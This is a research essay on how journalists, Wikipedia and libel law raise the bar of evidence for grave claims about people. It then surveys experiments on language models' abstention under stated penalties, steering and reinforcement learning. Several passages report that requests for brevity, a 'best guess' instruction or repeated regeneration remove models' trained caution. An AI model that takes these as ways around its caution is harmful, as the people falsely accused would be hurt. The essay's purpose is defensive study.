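Reuters tells its staff that "charges should not be conveyed as a sign of guilt" and that allegations are not facts. Newspapers can break even this seemingly simple rule by accident. While a jury was still deliberating, the Express & Star published a story saying that the defendant had been convicted of supplying drugs. The paper had written the story in advance, and somebody put it online by mistake. The jury acquitted him. IPSO accepted that publication was accidental but held that this did not make the breach less serious.

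AP also considers whether to name the suspect at all. It generally doesn't identify minors accused of crimes, though a manager may weigh the severity of the alleged crime when considering an exception. AP has also stopped naming adult suspects in minor crime stories. Daniszewski explains in *Why we're no longer naming suspects in minor crime stories* that AP usually covers only the arrest. It may never learn that prosecutors dropped the charge or a court acquitted the suspect, while the story stays online and can lose that person a job. The Hill's *AP will no longer name suspects in minor crime stories* notes that AP still names suspects in significant crimes such as murder, where public safety may require it.

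AP names people in the gravest cases and withholds their names in petty ones because the public benefit of naming them differs, although this looks like the reverse of a higher bar for grave claims. Readers gain almost nothing from the name of a man arrested for a petty theft, so even a modest risk to him outweighs that benefit. A murder charge does far more harm if it is wrong, but the public needs the name more, and AP will also follow the case to its end. The last point is probably the most useful for a model, whose information about a local case may well stop at the arrest.

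British law also restricts true reports. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can, as a starting point, expect privacy about it until they are charged. 2 Hare Court's *Anonymity for Criminal Suspects* (2025) stresses that this is only a starting point, so a publisher can still argue that the facts of a case justify naming someone. A publisher that loses that argument may have to pay damages. *Why media were able to report the identities of Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor* describes the case of a man whom police arrested after the Manchester bombing and released without charge. A court awarded him £83,000 after MailOnline published his name and picture.

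Tobitt (2023), in *Secret police*, reports that publishers are warier than ever of covering investigations before anyone is charged, and that true stories go untold as a result. This is the harm from silence in the earlier formula, and it affects people like the parent asking about a swimming coach.

### Asking the accused

AP requires "significant efforts" to reach anyone its coverage may show in a bad light, and a reasonable time for them to answer. If nobody answers, AP has to explain in the story how it tried to reach them. The British code has no such general duty, though IPSO may find that a paper failed to take care because it didn't ask for comment. How long a paper should wait depends on how urgent the story is. Mail Online gave a hotel company's press office an hour and a half to respond to a story about a hotel turning homeless people away. The story was wrong and not urgent, and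 IPSO thought the time inadequate.

Seeking a reply is partly a matter of fairness, but the reply is also evidence. The tuner may explain in one sentence that the fraudster was another man with his name. A denial doesn't settle the matter, since guilty people deny things too. IPSO rejected Tony Blair's complaint about a Daily Mail story alleging that he had tried to avoid giving evidence to a parliamentary inquiry. The paper had several confidential sources, contacted those involved, printed his denial and presented the account as a claim.

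### Illness and suicide

The rules on reporting illness are mainly about privacy. The British code entitles everyone to respect for their physical and mental health, and requires editors to justify publishing medical details without consent. When the Sunday World correctly reported that a man was in intensive care with Covid-19, IPSO still found a breach because the article had revealed private medical information at a time of shock for his family. The code allows editors to defend an intrusion into privacy, but not an inaccuracy, on public interest grounds.

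The rules on suicide exist largely to protect vulnerable readers. Under the British code, the press should avoid excessive detail about the method, in case others copy it, and AP has a similar policy. Daniszewski (2018) writes in *How and when we report on suicides* that suicide is an area where AP favours "not saying all that we know". IPSO also warns against giving a reason for a suicide, according to iMediaEthics' *UK Journalists have new guidance for reporting on suicides*.

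None of this specifies how sure a reporter must be that a death was suicide. The closest is IPSO's advice to be cautious when speculating about the cause of any death. The natural course is to wait for the inquest, the public hearing at which a coroner examines the death. IPSO's *Reporting on suicide* points out that reporting an inquest can clear up rumours. An inquest also gives a paper evidence to show a regulator. A woman complained about the headline "Killed by a Yorkshire pud", saying that nobody had mentioned Yorkshire puddings at her father's inquest. The reporter's notes recorded that her father had choked on several items of food, including a Yorkshire pudding, and the complaint failed.

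### Wikipedia's policy on living people

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who summarise what others have published and don't telephone anyone, so they are closer to a language model than to an AP reporter. Their policy on living people followed a 2005 hoax, in which an anonymous user wrote that the journalist John Seigenthaler had briefly been suspected of involvement in the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy, and that nothing was ever proved. The text stayed up for about four months.

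Under Wikipedia's policy, editors must remove, without waiting for a discussion, any contentious material about a living person that is unsourced or poorly sourced. An allegation about a public figure needs multiple reliable third-party sources, and an editor who can't find them should leave it out. If the person has denied the allegation, the article should report the denial too.

Wikipedia's rule is stricter for people who are not public figures. Unless there is a conviction, editors "must seriously consider not including" material suggesting that such a person committed a crime or stands accused of one, which is a strong presumption against inclusion but not a ban. Wikipedia treats any living person accused of a crime as innocent until a court convicts them, and accusations, arrests and charges don't count as convictions.

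Two parts of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons suit grave claims especially well. The policy can apply for up to about two years after someone dies, particularly in the case of a possible suicide, because the family is still alive. It also presumes that anyone born within the past 115 years is living unless a reliable source confirms the death, so editors can't add a false report that a 60-year-old has died without a source.

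The policy also forbids editors to use trial transcripts and other court records to support claims about living people. A court record is about the best evidence that someone was convicted, but an amateur who finds a fraud conviction under the tuner's name still has to work out whether it is the same man. A reporter at the trial has usually done that already. Relying on reporters, however, exposes Wikipedia to the press's mistakes. On the afternoon of the Tucson shooting, an editor could have found several normally reliable outlets wrongly reporting that Giffords was dead.

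### How libel law treats gravity

English libel law gives the clearest statement that graver claims need more care. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued the Sunday Times over an article on the fall of his government that left out his explanation. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999) the House of Lords accepted that a newspaper could sometimes escape liability for a claim it couldn't prove, if it had behaved responsibly. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judging whether it had. The first was the seriousness of the allegation, because a graver charge misinforms the public and harms the person more if it is untrue.

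The other factors in the case, which the Sunday Times lost, were the nature of the information and how far it was a matter of public concern, its source, the steps taken to verify it, its status (for example, whether an official inquiry had already looked into it), its urgency, whether the paper sought the claimant's comment, whether it printed the gist of his side, the tone of the article, and the circumstances of publication, including the timing.

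Lord Nicholls had himself held in *Re H*, a few years earlier, that the seriousness of an allegation does not raise the standard of proof. The two positions are compatible because an unsure editor, unlike a judge, can do more reporting or leave the story out.

Parliament replaced the *Reynolds* defence with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. A publisher must now show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. The Supreme Court held in *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020) that the ten *Reynolds* factors are not a checklist. Failing to ask the claimant for comment can still defeat the defence, but asking is not strictly required.

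American law depends more on who the subject is. Since *New York Times v Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel has to prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A publisher is reckless only if it actually had serious doubts about the claim, so a newspaper that was careless but honest wins. The courts later extended this rule to other public figures. For private people, *Gertz v Robert Welch* (1974) let each state choose its own standard as long as it required some fault, and most chose negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Reasonable care depends partly on how much damage a false statement would do, so graver claims about private people require more care.

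The American rule partly addresses the worry that a high bar protects the powerful, because it makes accusing the minister who takes bribes less risky than accusing the tuner. The Supreme Court also argued in *Sullivan* that if every factual error could bring ruinous damages, critics of officials would keep quiet about things that are true.

Neither country lets a publisher escape liability simply by attributing a claim to someone else. Under the repetition rule, a newspaper that prints "neighbours say he is a thief" and pleads truth has to prove that he is a thief, not just that the neighbours said so. Exceptions include fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. The 2013 Act also protects an accurate and impartial account of a dispute to which the claimant was a party, even if the publisher didn't verify the allegations. No general exemption of that kind covers a chatbot that writes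 "according to one website", and people have begun to sue over what chatbots write about them.

English courts also distinguish three levels of accusation: that someone is guilty, that there are reasonable grounds to suspect them, and that there are grounds to investigate them. A publisher that pleads truth must prove the accusation at the level its words conveyed. These levels correspond roughly to a person's status in a criminal case.

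Libel law is a poor guide to severity in general, though. A New York court held in 1912 that a false obituary was not libellous because dying is not disgraceful. The dead can't sue, so parents who read a false report that their dead son took his own life usually have no libel claim. A developer that set its evidential bar by the risk of a lawsuit would protect people fairly well against false claims about convictions, but hardly at all against false claims about deaths.

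### What journalists actually check

In practice, journalists verify claims less strictly than their handbooks require. For *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013), Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed 28 Canadian newspaper journalists about how they had checked particular stories. Some had compared several sources or gone to original documents. The journalists took special care with small details that are easy to check, such as the spelling of names, but were often more relaxed about other claims. They may take this care because misspelt names are embarrassing and bring angry letters, but such errors are rarely the most harmful.

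In *The When, Why, How and So-What of Verifications* (2019), Aviv Barnoy and Zvi Reich asked Israeli reporters to reconstruct how they put together individual published items. They too found that reporters verify selectively and rely a good deal on trust. Both studies depend on journalists' own accounts, so if anything they probably overstate how carefully reporters verify.

News agencies can also spread unchecked errors. *Former employees raise concerns about Reuters' speed over accuracy slip-ups* describes a debate at which former staff said the agency had, at least twice, repeated other outlets' inaccurate stories without checking the primary sources. The accusation comes from ex-employees and concerns an earlier period, but it shows how fifty articles can rest on one unchecked report.

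Corrections are rarer than newsroom codes would suggest. AP promises to label every correction clearly and asks subscribers who used the wrong information to run the correction too. But Scott Maier's *Setting the Record Straight* (2007) examined 1,220 American newspaper stories in which the people quoted or described had found factual errors, and the papers had corrected fewer than 2% of them. Most of those errors were not grave, and many people never complained, so the correction rate for a false murder accusation is presumably much higher.

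### What readers do with hedges and corrections

In *Lewis v Daily Telegraph* (1964), the House of Lords considered reports that the police fraud squad was investigating a company's affairs. It held that an ordinary reader would not take an investigation to mean guilt. Psychologists have since tested a similar assumption.

In *Incrimination Through Innuendo*, Daniel Wegner and colleagues (1981) ran three experiments in which people read headlines about unfamiliar men and then rated the men. A headline could be an assertion ("Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia"), a question ("Is Bob Talbert Linked with Mafia?"), a denial, or a neutral report that the man had arrived in town. Questions did nearly as much damage as assertions, and even denials left a somewhat worse impression than neutral headlines. In another experiment, attributing the headline to a less credible newspaper weakened assertions more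 than questions, perhaps because readers don't ask whether a question is reliable.

These were quick ratings of strangers based on a headline alone, and a full article or a careful chatbot answer gives the reader more to go on. But a landlord who asks about an unknown tenant and reads two lines has about as little information. The findings suggest that "there are unconfirmed reports of fraud" may do most of the harm of a flat accusation while being much less useful. If so, hedging doesn't justify a lower evidential bar.

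Correcting a false accusation may not fully repair the damage. In *Belief Echoes*, Emily Thorson (2016) had people read that a fictional political candidate had taken money from a convicted felon. Those who read a correction immediately afterwards mostly stopped believing the story, but they still rated the candidate lower than people who had never seen the accusation. Thorson calls this lingering effect a belief echo.

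Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small average effect after it was corrected (r = −0.05, where 0 would mean that the correction had removed the effect completely). That result is only just distinguishable from zero. Corrections worked less well when the original source was credible, when people had met the claim several times, and when time had passed. All three conditions are likely when a trusted chatbot falsely says for months that someone was convicted of a crime before anyone notices the error.

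The experiments also show the correction to everyone in the correction group. A chatbot's developer, by contrast, may fix the model without the landlord ever hearing about it. A company that stores conversations could in principle trace the users who received the false claim and write to them, as AP does with its subscribers. Without such notices, a correction protects only people who ask later, so most of the care has to come before the model makes the claim.

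### What a model with search can copy

| Newsroom step | Can a model with search do it? |
|---|---|
| State the exact legal status, with its date | Yes |
| Look for a later acquittal, appeal or dropped charge | Partly, since many outcomes never reach the web |
| Trace copied reports to one origin | Partly, where the pages credit their source |
| Check that a record concerns the right person | Partly, if age, town and occupation match |
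| Wait for an official or the family to confirm a death | Yes, by finding a published statement |
| Find the accused's published denial | Yes |
| Ask the accused, the hospital or the family | No |
| Reach earlier readers with a correction | No, only the developer could |

The first step is easy, and a model should rarely get it wrong when it has the source text. Establishing the later outcome is harder. If a model finds an arrest from 2019 and no verdict, it can follow AP's reasoning about minor crimes and leave the name out, instead of adding a caveat that the outcome is unknown. Wegner's results suggest that readers would give that caveat little weight.

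The largest gap is that chatbots don't telephone the subject, as reporters do. Voice agents can already place calls, but giving the model that ability wouldn't really close the gap. A reporter calls a handful of people about a story that an editor has decided is worth running, whereas a chatbot may get questions about thousands of private individuals in an hour. From a call, the tuner would learn that a stranger was asking whether he had been to prison, which most people would find alarming even if the model then left the accusation out.

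A model can rely on outlets whose reporters ask for comment, and prefer stories that include the reply. Wikipedia does roughly this, and its policy is a better template for a model than AP's handbook, which is written for reporters who can call the hospital. Under Wikipedia's rules, the tuner's supposed conviction stays out unless reliable sources report it, and the minister's alleged bribes go in, along with his denial, once several reliable sources have reported them. The swimming coach's case is harder because, if police have charged him but no court has convicted him, the same rules will usually keep his name out, and the parent will have to learn of the charge from somebody else.

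## Experiments on whether models answer less when errors cost more

A model can apply a higher evidential bar to a claim about a fraud conviction than to one about a chess prize only if the consequences of a mistake affect whether it answers. Most researchers who have tested this state the consequences in the prompt, beside a trivia question, and count how often the model abstains. That is an easier test than the landlord's question, because the landlord won't mention how a mistake would affect the tuner.

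### The stated scoring rule

Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions will be scored. In their *Nature* paper of April 2026, they add a line after each question. With a threshold of 75%, for example, the line instructs the model to abstain if its probability of being right is below 75%, and states that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. This scoring is equivalent to the 3-point penalty described earlier.

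In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading models, which newer ones have since replaced. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. The scores below are averages per question, and a model that always abstains gets 0.

| | 50% (a mistake costs 1) | 75% (costs 3) | 90% (costs 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
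| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At 75% and 90%, every model would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at 90% means that fewer than nine in ten of the answers given were right. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 1.01 points per question at 90%, where 9 points were deducted per mistake, so it got at least 11% of all the questions wrong. For Gemini 3 Pro the minimum is 17%.

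Stating the rule did help, though. When the researchers deducted 1 point for each mistake without telling the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When they announced the penalty, the scores rose to 0.18 and 0.22. So these models respond to stated penalties, but much too weakly at the high thresholds that matter for grave claims.

The opposite instruction made a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, answer far more questions, but most of the additional answers were wrong. With no rule in the prompt, it declined 63% of the questions and got 21% wrong. When told never to abstain and to make its best guess, it declined 1.5% and got 77% wrong, while its right answers rose only from 16% to 22%. A landlord who adds "just give me your best guess" to a prompt may likewise remove most of a model's caution.

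Kalai and colleagues also tried adding a check to the rule, in which the model answers twice, judges whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This raised the scores of all four models at every penalty. An invented conviction might well be for fraud in the first answer and theft in the second, and the check would catch it. The check would miss a false conviction that the model had learned from an inaccurate web page, because both answers would be the same.

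### One line that offers "I abstain"

When abstention rises under such a rule, the model may be comparing its chance of being right with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to a prompt that mentions abstaining. Dongsun Moon, an independent researcher, separated the two in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026). Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They came from four open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the 1,000 questions came from TriviaQA, a general trivia set, and half from PopQA, which Moon sampled evenly from the best-known to the most obscure subjects.

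Moon tested 500 of the questions under the scoring rule, with and without an extra line asking the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a 75% threshold, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so the checkpoints answered slightly more often when the rule required more certainty.

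Four other open models had more room to abstain than the model already abstaining on 93% of questions. They abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, yet their abstention rates rose by at most 3.4 points. A constant rate could also be consistent with a model's ratings if it rated nearly all its answers below 50%, but those ratings could still be wrong. Moon's later tests suggest that the checkpoints could have gained points by answering many more questions at 50%.

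Moon also looked for decisions that contradicted each other, such as declining a question at 50% and answering it at 90%. Without the extra line, such contradictions occurred on 13.5% of questions on average and on 40% for one checkpoint. Some of them could be noise, or the number in the prompt could change the model's estimate of its chances, which the experiment can't rule out.

Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. Asking the model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, without giving a threshold, produced a rate of 55%.

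If a developer instructs a model never to say that someone committed a crime unless it is 99% sure, and accusations then drop sharply, Moon's results suggest that the 99% figure may not have contributed to the drop. To find out, the developer would have to change the figure to 60% and see whether accusations increase again.

### Supplying the probability

A model might ignore the threshold because it estimates poorly how likely its answer is to be correct. To test this, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, added the scoring rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability was 80%, a model that followed the rule would give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

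Moon scored the responses on a scale where 1 means a sharp switch in the right places and 0 means that the threshold has no effect. The average was 0.037. The scale is strict, since one gradual curve centred on exactly the right thresholds would score only 0.22, but the average was far below even that. In two of the four model families, the model's own assessment of the answer also affected responses about as much as the stated probability did, so their results don't completely isolate how they compared that probability with the threshold.

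When the prompt contained little besides the numbers, with no real question or answer, the average rose to 0.182, and one checkpoint reached 0.51. So some of these models can compare two percentages in the abstract, at least roughly, but they mostly fail to do it when deciding about an actual answer, as they would have to for any question about the tuner.

Larger models seem to do better. OLMo 2 scored 0.01 with 7 billion parameters and 0.25 with 32 billion, and scores also rose with size in the two other families where Moon could compare sizes. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but with the "I abstain" line, its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only 3.4 points between 50% and 90%. Evidently, a model that follows the rule when given the probability won't necessarily follow it otherwise.

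Moon tested no model above 32 billion parameters, and Kalai's four models abstained more as the threshold rose, so the results don't show that the leading models ignore thresholds altogether. But the two studies agree on high thresholds. All 12 of Moon's checkpoints scored worse at the 75% threshold than they would have if they had abstained on every question.

### Training the decision, or taking it away from the model

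Moon then fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B (trained the finished model a little further) on 2,276 trivia questions. Some training examples included the rule, with a threshold of 50% or 90%, and included an answer only when the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded that threshold. Examples with no rule, or with an instruction never to abstain, always included an answer.

As it should, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%: 31% at 50%, 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. But at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered most often, it answered only 17%. It had learned something about the two thresholds in its training but not the rule that connects them.

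The learned caution was also fragile. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions answered at 75% rose from 1% to over 92%. People often ask chatbots for short replies, so a safeguard against false accusations that fails under that request would offer little protection.

A second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. It answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, and almost never contradicted itself. It still failed a test, fixed in advance by Moon, of whether its decisions at new thresholds matched the training rule. The request for brevity again made it answer 93% of questions. This was a single training run with more examples than the first version had, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

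The same training worked better on another small model, Qwen2.5-7B. At a 75% threshold, which wasn't in its training, its score rose from −0.054 to 0.088, better than it would have scored by never answering. Moon's experiments therefore leave open the possibility that training can teach a model to follow a threshold. Other researchers have tried to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises a model for its own answers.

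Moon also took the decision away from the model entirely. In a fresh chat, a program asked the model whether its own answer was true, and read off the probability it assigned to "true". The program corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the result exceeded the threshold. For the 12 original checkpoints, this is how the released answers compared with those given under the "I abstain" line:

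| Threshold | Answered under the line | Released by the program | Right, of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | 89% |

The program can't release more answers as the threshold rises, whatever the model does. But its accuracy depends on the correction, which was fitted here using the test questions' own answers, and a developer wouldn't have those. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the program released 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored lower than if it had released none. A filter tuned on trivia could easily fail in the same way on questions about criminal records.

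### Does confidence cause abstention?

None of this shows whether a model's confidence affects its decision to abstain. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

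GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, got 64% right when it had to answer. When it was given a fifth option, to abstain, it did so on 57% of the questions. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would abstain on far better than their difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. Abstention ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models in the main analysis, so a developer who relied on a model's default caution would get very different results depending on the model.

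Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by directly changing Gemma 3 27B's confidence. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence ones. They then added or subtracted this difference, a method called activation steering, while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence.

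This is good evidence of a causal link, but the researchers sorted the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the abstain option. The pattern they added may therefore have pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining, as well as changing its confidence in the answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to shifted confidence, but they measured that shift with the same gap.

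When steering raised the share of questions Gemma answered from a third to 93%, the share of its answers that were right fell only from 59% to 54%, so the questions it had skipped were not much harder for it than the others. Given one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o and 50% by chance. If the bar were raised, a model like Gemma would be almost as likely to withhold the coach's real conviction as the tuner's invented one.

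In the last part of the study, the prompt stated a threshold between 0% and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was generally too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Kalai's four models were not cautious enough. The difference may come partly from this study's prompt, which described abstaining as seeking advice from an all-knowing oracle, an attractive alternative to guessing.

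The same prompt barely affected Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and picked one that worked. So the sensitivity to wording that Moon found in smaller models also appears in a 27-billion-parameter model.

### Penalties and rewards

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) introduces RiskEval, a test in which the stated penalty for an error ranges from 0 to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is about 99% confident, as in the tuner's case. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, models hardly changed how often they abstained across that range. Their stated confidence was often informative, and applying a simple threshold to it afterwards would have avoided large losses.

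That is compatible with the steering experiment, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips while the penalty barely affects how many it skips. For grave claims, a model needs to respond to both confidence and the penalty. If it skips its least certain answers but skips the same number at every penalty, it will require no more confidence to accuse a person than to name a bridge.

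In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues varied the points for right answers, wrong answers and refusals on multiple-choice questions. Leading models of the time refused more as the penalty for errors grew, but they still answered too often when it was high and refused too often when it was low. They did better when the researchers had them answer the question, estimate the chance of being right, and work out whether answering would score better than refusing, all as separate steps. A developer could copy this fairly easily by having the model draft its reply about the tuner, rate its confidence in each claim separately, and then decide what to keep.

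Rewards for abstaining may work better than penalties for error. Moon reports that *I-CALM* (Haotian Zong and colleagues, 2026) found models' willingness to answer far more sensitive to a reward for abstaining than to the size of the penalty. Moon interprets this to mean that the existence of a reward matters more than its amount. In Kalai's rule the threshold is the reward, so this would explain why changing the threshold had so little effect in the small models.

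If that carries over to real conversations, an instruction that describes a good alternative might prevent more false accusations than one that stresses how harmful they are. For the parent asking about the swimming coach, the alternative could be the official background check. This is a guess from trivia experiments, but it would be easy to test.

### Recognising a name

Research on the internal workings of language models suggests another reason an evidential bar might fail. Whether a model answers a question about someone depends partly on whether it recognises the name.

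In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues studied small Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features. Some features became active for names the model knew and others for names it didn't, across athletes, films, cities and songs. When the researchers strengthened an "unknown" feature, the model declined questions about famous people that it could normally answer. When they strengthened a "known" feature, it made up facts about people it would normally have declined to discuss.

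*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this default, so the model says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for the made-up Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated those features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

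This mechanism probably protects the piano tuner, whose name the model is unlikely to recognise unless he shares it with someone famous. It protects moderately well-known people much less. Anthropic asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he hadn't written. Probably his name was familiar enough to switch off the default, although the model couldn't recall any particular paper of his.

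The same could happen with a grave claim. Suppose a model was trained on hundreds of articles about a town councillor, all on parking and planning permission. If someone asks what she was convicted of, the model may answer because it recognises her name, even though none of those articles is relevant. Neither study tested claims about crime, so we don't know how often this happens.

Some evidence suggests that models also evaluate the particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues could predict Gemma 3's confidence fairly well from its internal activity after it had read the answer options, but hardly at all just before, when it had already processed the question and any names in it. This is encouraging, but the landlord doesn't supply a list of options. When a model writes freely, it may have decided to answer before it has produced anything to evaluate.

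A tester can check for this without looking inside the model by asking about the same person and changing only the claim. The record covers the councillor's parking policy but not her supposed conviction, so the tester would compare how often the model answers questions about each. Comparing famous people with obscure ones would not reveal the problem.

### Severity that nobody states

None of these experiments varied severity. The researchers stated the penalty for an error and applied the same penalty to a question about a vice president as to one about a prize. A model answering the landlord has to identify, without being told, that "served eight months for fraud" could lose someone a home, and then require more evidence for it than for "learned his trade in Newark". Because the penalties were stated, the experiments tested only the second step.

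Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties, set to suit the context, could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. They also note that assessing different harms is hard.

A model could also handle grave claims well and still fail every test described here. Developers can train a model to be careful about accusations in general without having it do any arithmetic, and the *Apertus 1.5* models' refusals to discuss private people may reflect similar training. The failures with stated thresholds are therefore strongest as evidence against writing a percentage into the prompt and trusting the model to apply it. They are weaker evidence against a fixed rule for a few categories, such as death and crime, which only requires the model or a separate program to recognise the category.

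A direct experiment on severity would in practice have to use invented people, because the researchers need complete control over their records. They could write documents in which one man won a chess tournament in 2014 and another was convicted of fraud in 2014, with equally good evidence for both, and then weaken the evidence step by step. If the model requires stronger evidence for grave claims, it should stop mentioning the conviction well before it stops mentioning the tournament.

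The result would be easier to interpret if some of the convictions had overwhelming support, since otherwise a model that never mentions any conviction would look perfect. It would also help if some of the harmless claims contained the same alarming words, such as a claim that a man wrote a thesis on fraud. A model that omits this claim too is reacting to the word "fraud" rather than to the harm.

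## Training models with unequal penalties for error

A developer who doesn't trust a model to follow a percentage in the prompt can try to train the caution into it. Most work on this uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a question several times, a grader scores each reply, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose the question is where the piano tuner learned his trade. The model doesn't know, and it replies eight times, six times with a wrong town and twice with "I don't know". If the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, all eight replies score −1. GRPO, the most widely used method, subtracts the group's average from each score. That leaves eight zeros, so the model learns nothing. On other questions a guess is sometimes right and scores above the average, while "I don't know" scores below it, so after thousands of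 questions the model almost always guesses.

If "I don't know" scores 0, the average for the tuner's question becomes −0.75. The abstentions are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong towns 0.25 below it, so the program makes abstaining more likely.

The size of the penalty matters once some answers are right. Suppose a model gives four right answers, two wrong ones and two abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the average score is 0.25, so abstaining, which scores 0, is below average and the model learns to abstain less. With a penalty of 9, the average falls to −1.75 and the model learns to abstain more. In general, a penalty of λ favours abstaining when the share of given answers that are right is below λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is the same as the evidential bar.

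This calculation is the same whatever the answer is about. A model trained with a penalty of 1 learns to assert any claim that is more likely true than false, whether the claim is about a bridge or a person's prison sentence.

### What a fixed penalty achieves

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the scores 1, 0 and −1 in *TruthRL*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions from the CRAG test, with retrieved documents to read. Some of the abstention figures below are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

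| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Trained with "I don't know" scored as an error | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained with "I don't know" scored 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Changing one number in the reward produced this large improvement. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model in the last row abstained 84.5% of the time.

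Wei and colleagues also tried giving half a point for abstaining, which sets the bar at 75%. Wrong answers fell further, to 15.8%, and abstentions rose to 33.7%. They preferred giving 0 for abstaining because it had the best overall score. But that score is right answers minus wrong ones, which assumes a 50% bar. With a 3-point penalty for each mistake, the half-point version would score higher, at 3.1 points per hundred questions against −1.6. In both versions, about a quarter of the answers the model gave were wrong, which is far too many for claims about fraud.

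Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, went on to much larger penalties. They had found that eleven leading models of the time typically abstained on under 1% of questions, even when the prompt threatened to deduct up to 100 points for a mistake. So they trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, for each penalty. These are the results on competition mathematics:

| Penalty | Bar | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
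|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

The first point of penalty removes almost half the errors and loses about one right answer in a hundred. Going from 5 to 10 also removes almost half of the remaining errors, but it loses 19 right answers in a hundred. A developer who can set only one penalty, and sets it high enough for claims about criminal convictions, will lose many correct answers on harmless subjects such as bridges.

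Few experiments set a bar close to the one a conviction requires. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining, and Mohamadi and colleagues calculate that its strictest setting amounted to a bar of 65%.

Asking repeatedly can also get an answer from a model trained to abstain. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 abstained 19.5% of the time. When Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again after each abstention, up to 64 times, abstentions fell to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but wrong or unusable answers also rose, from 3% to 7%. This is a sensible way to recover answers to puzzles. But a landlord who keeps pressing "regenerate" is doing the same thing with a question about the tuner, who is protected only if the model refuses to state a conviction every time.

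### Making the bar adjustable

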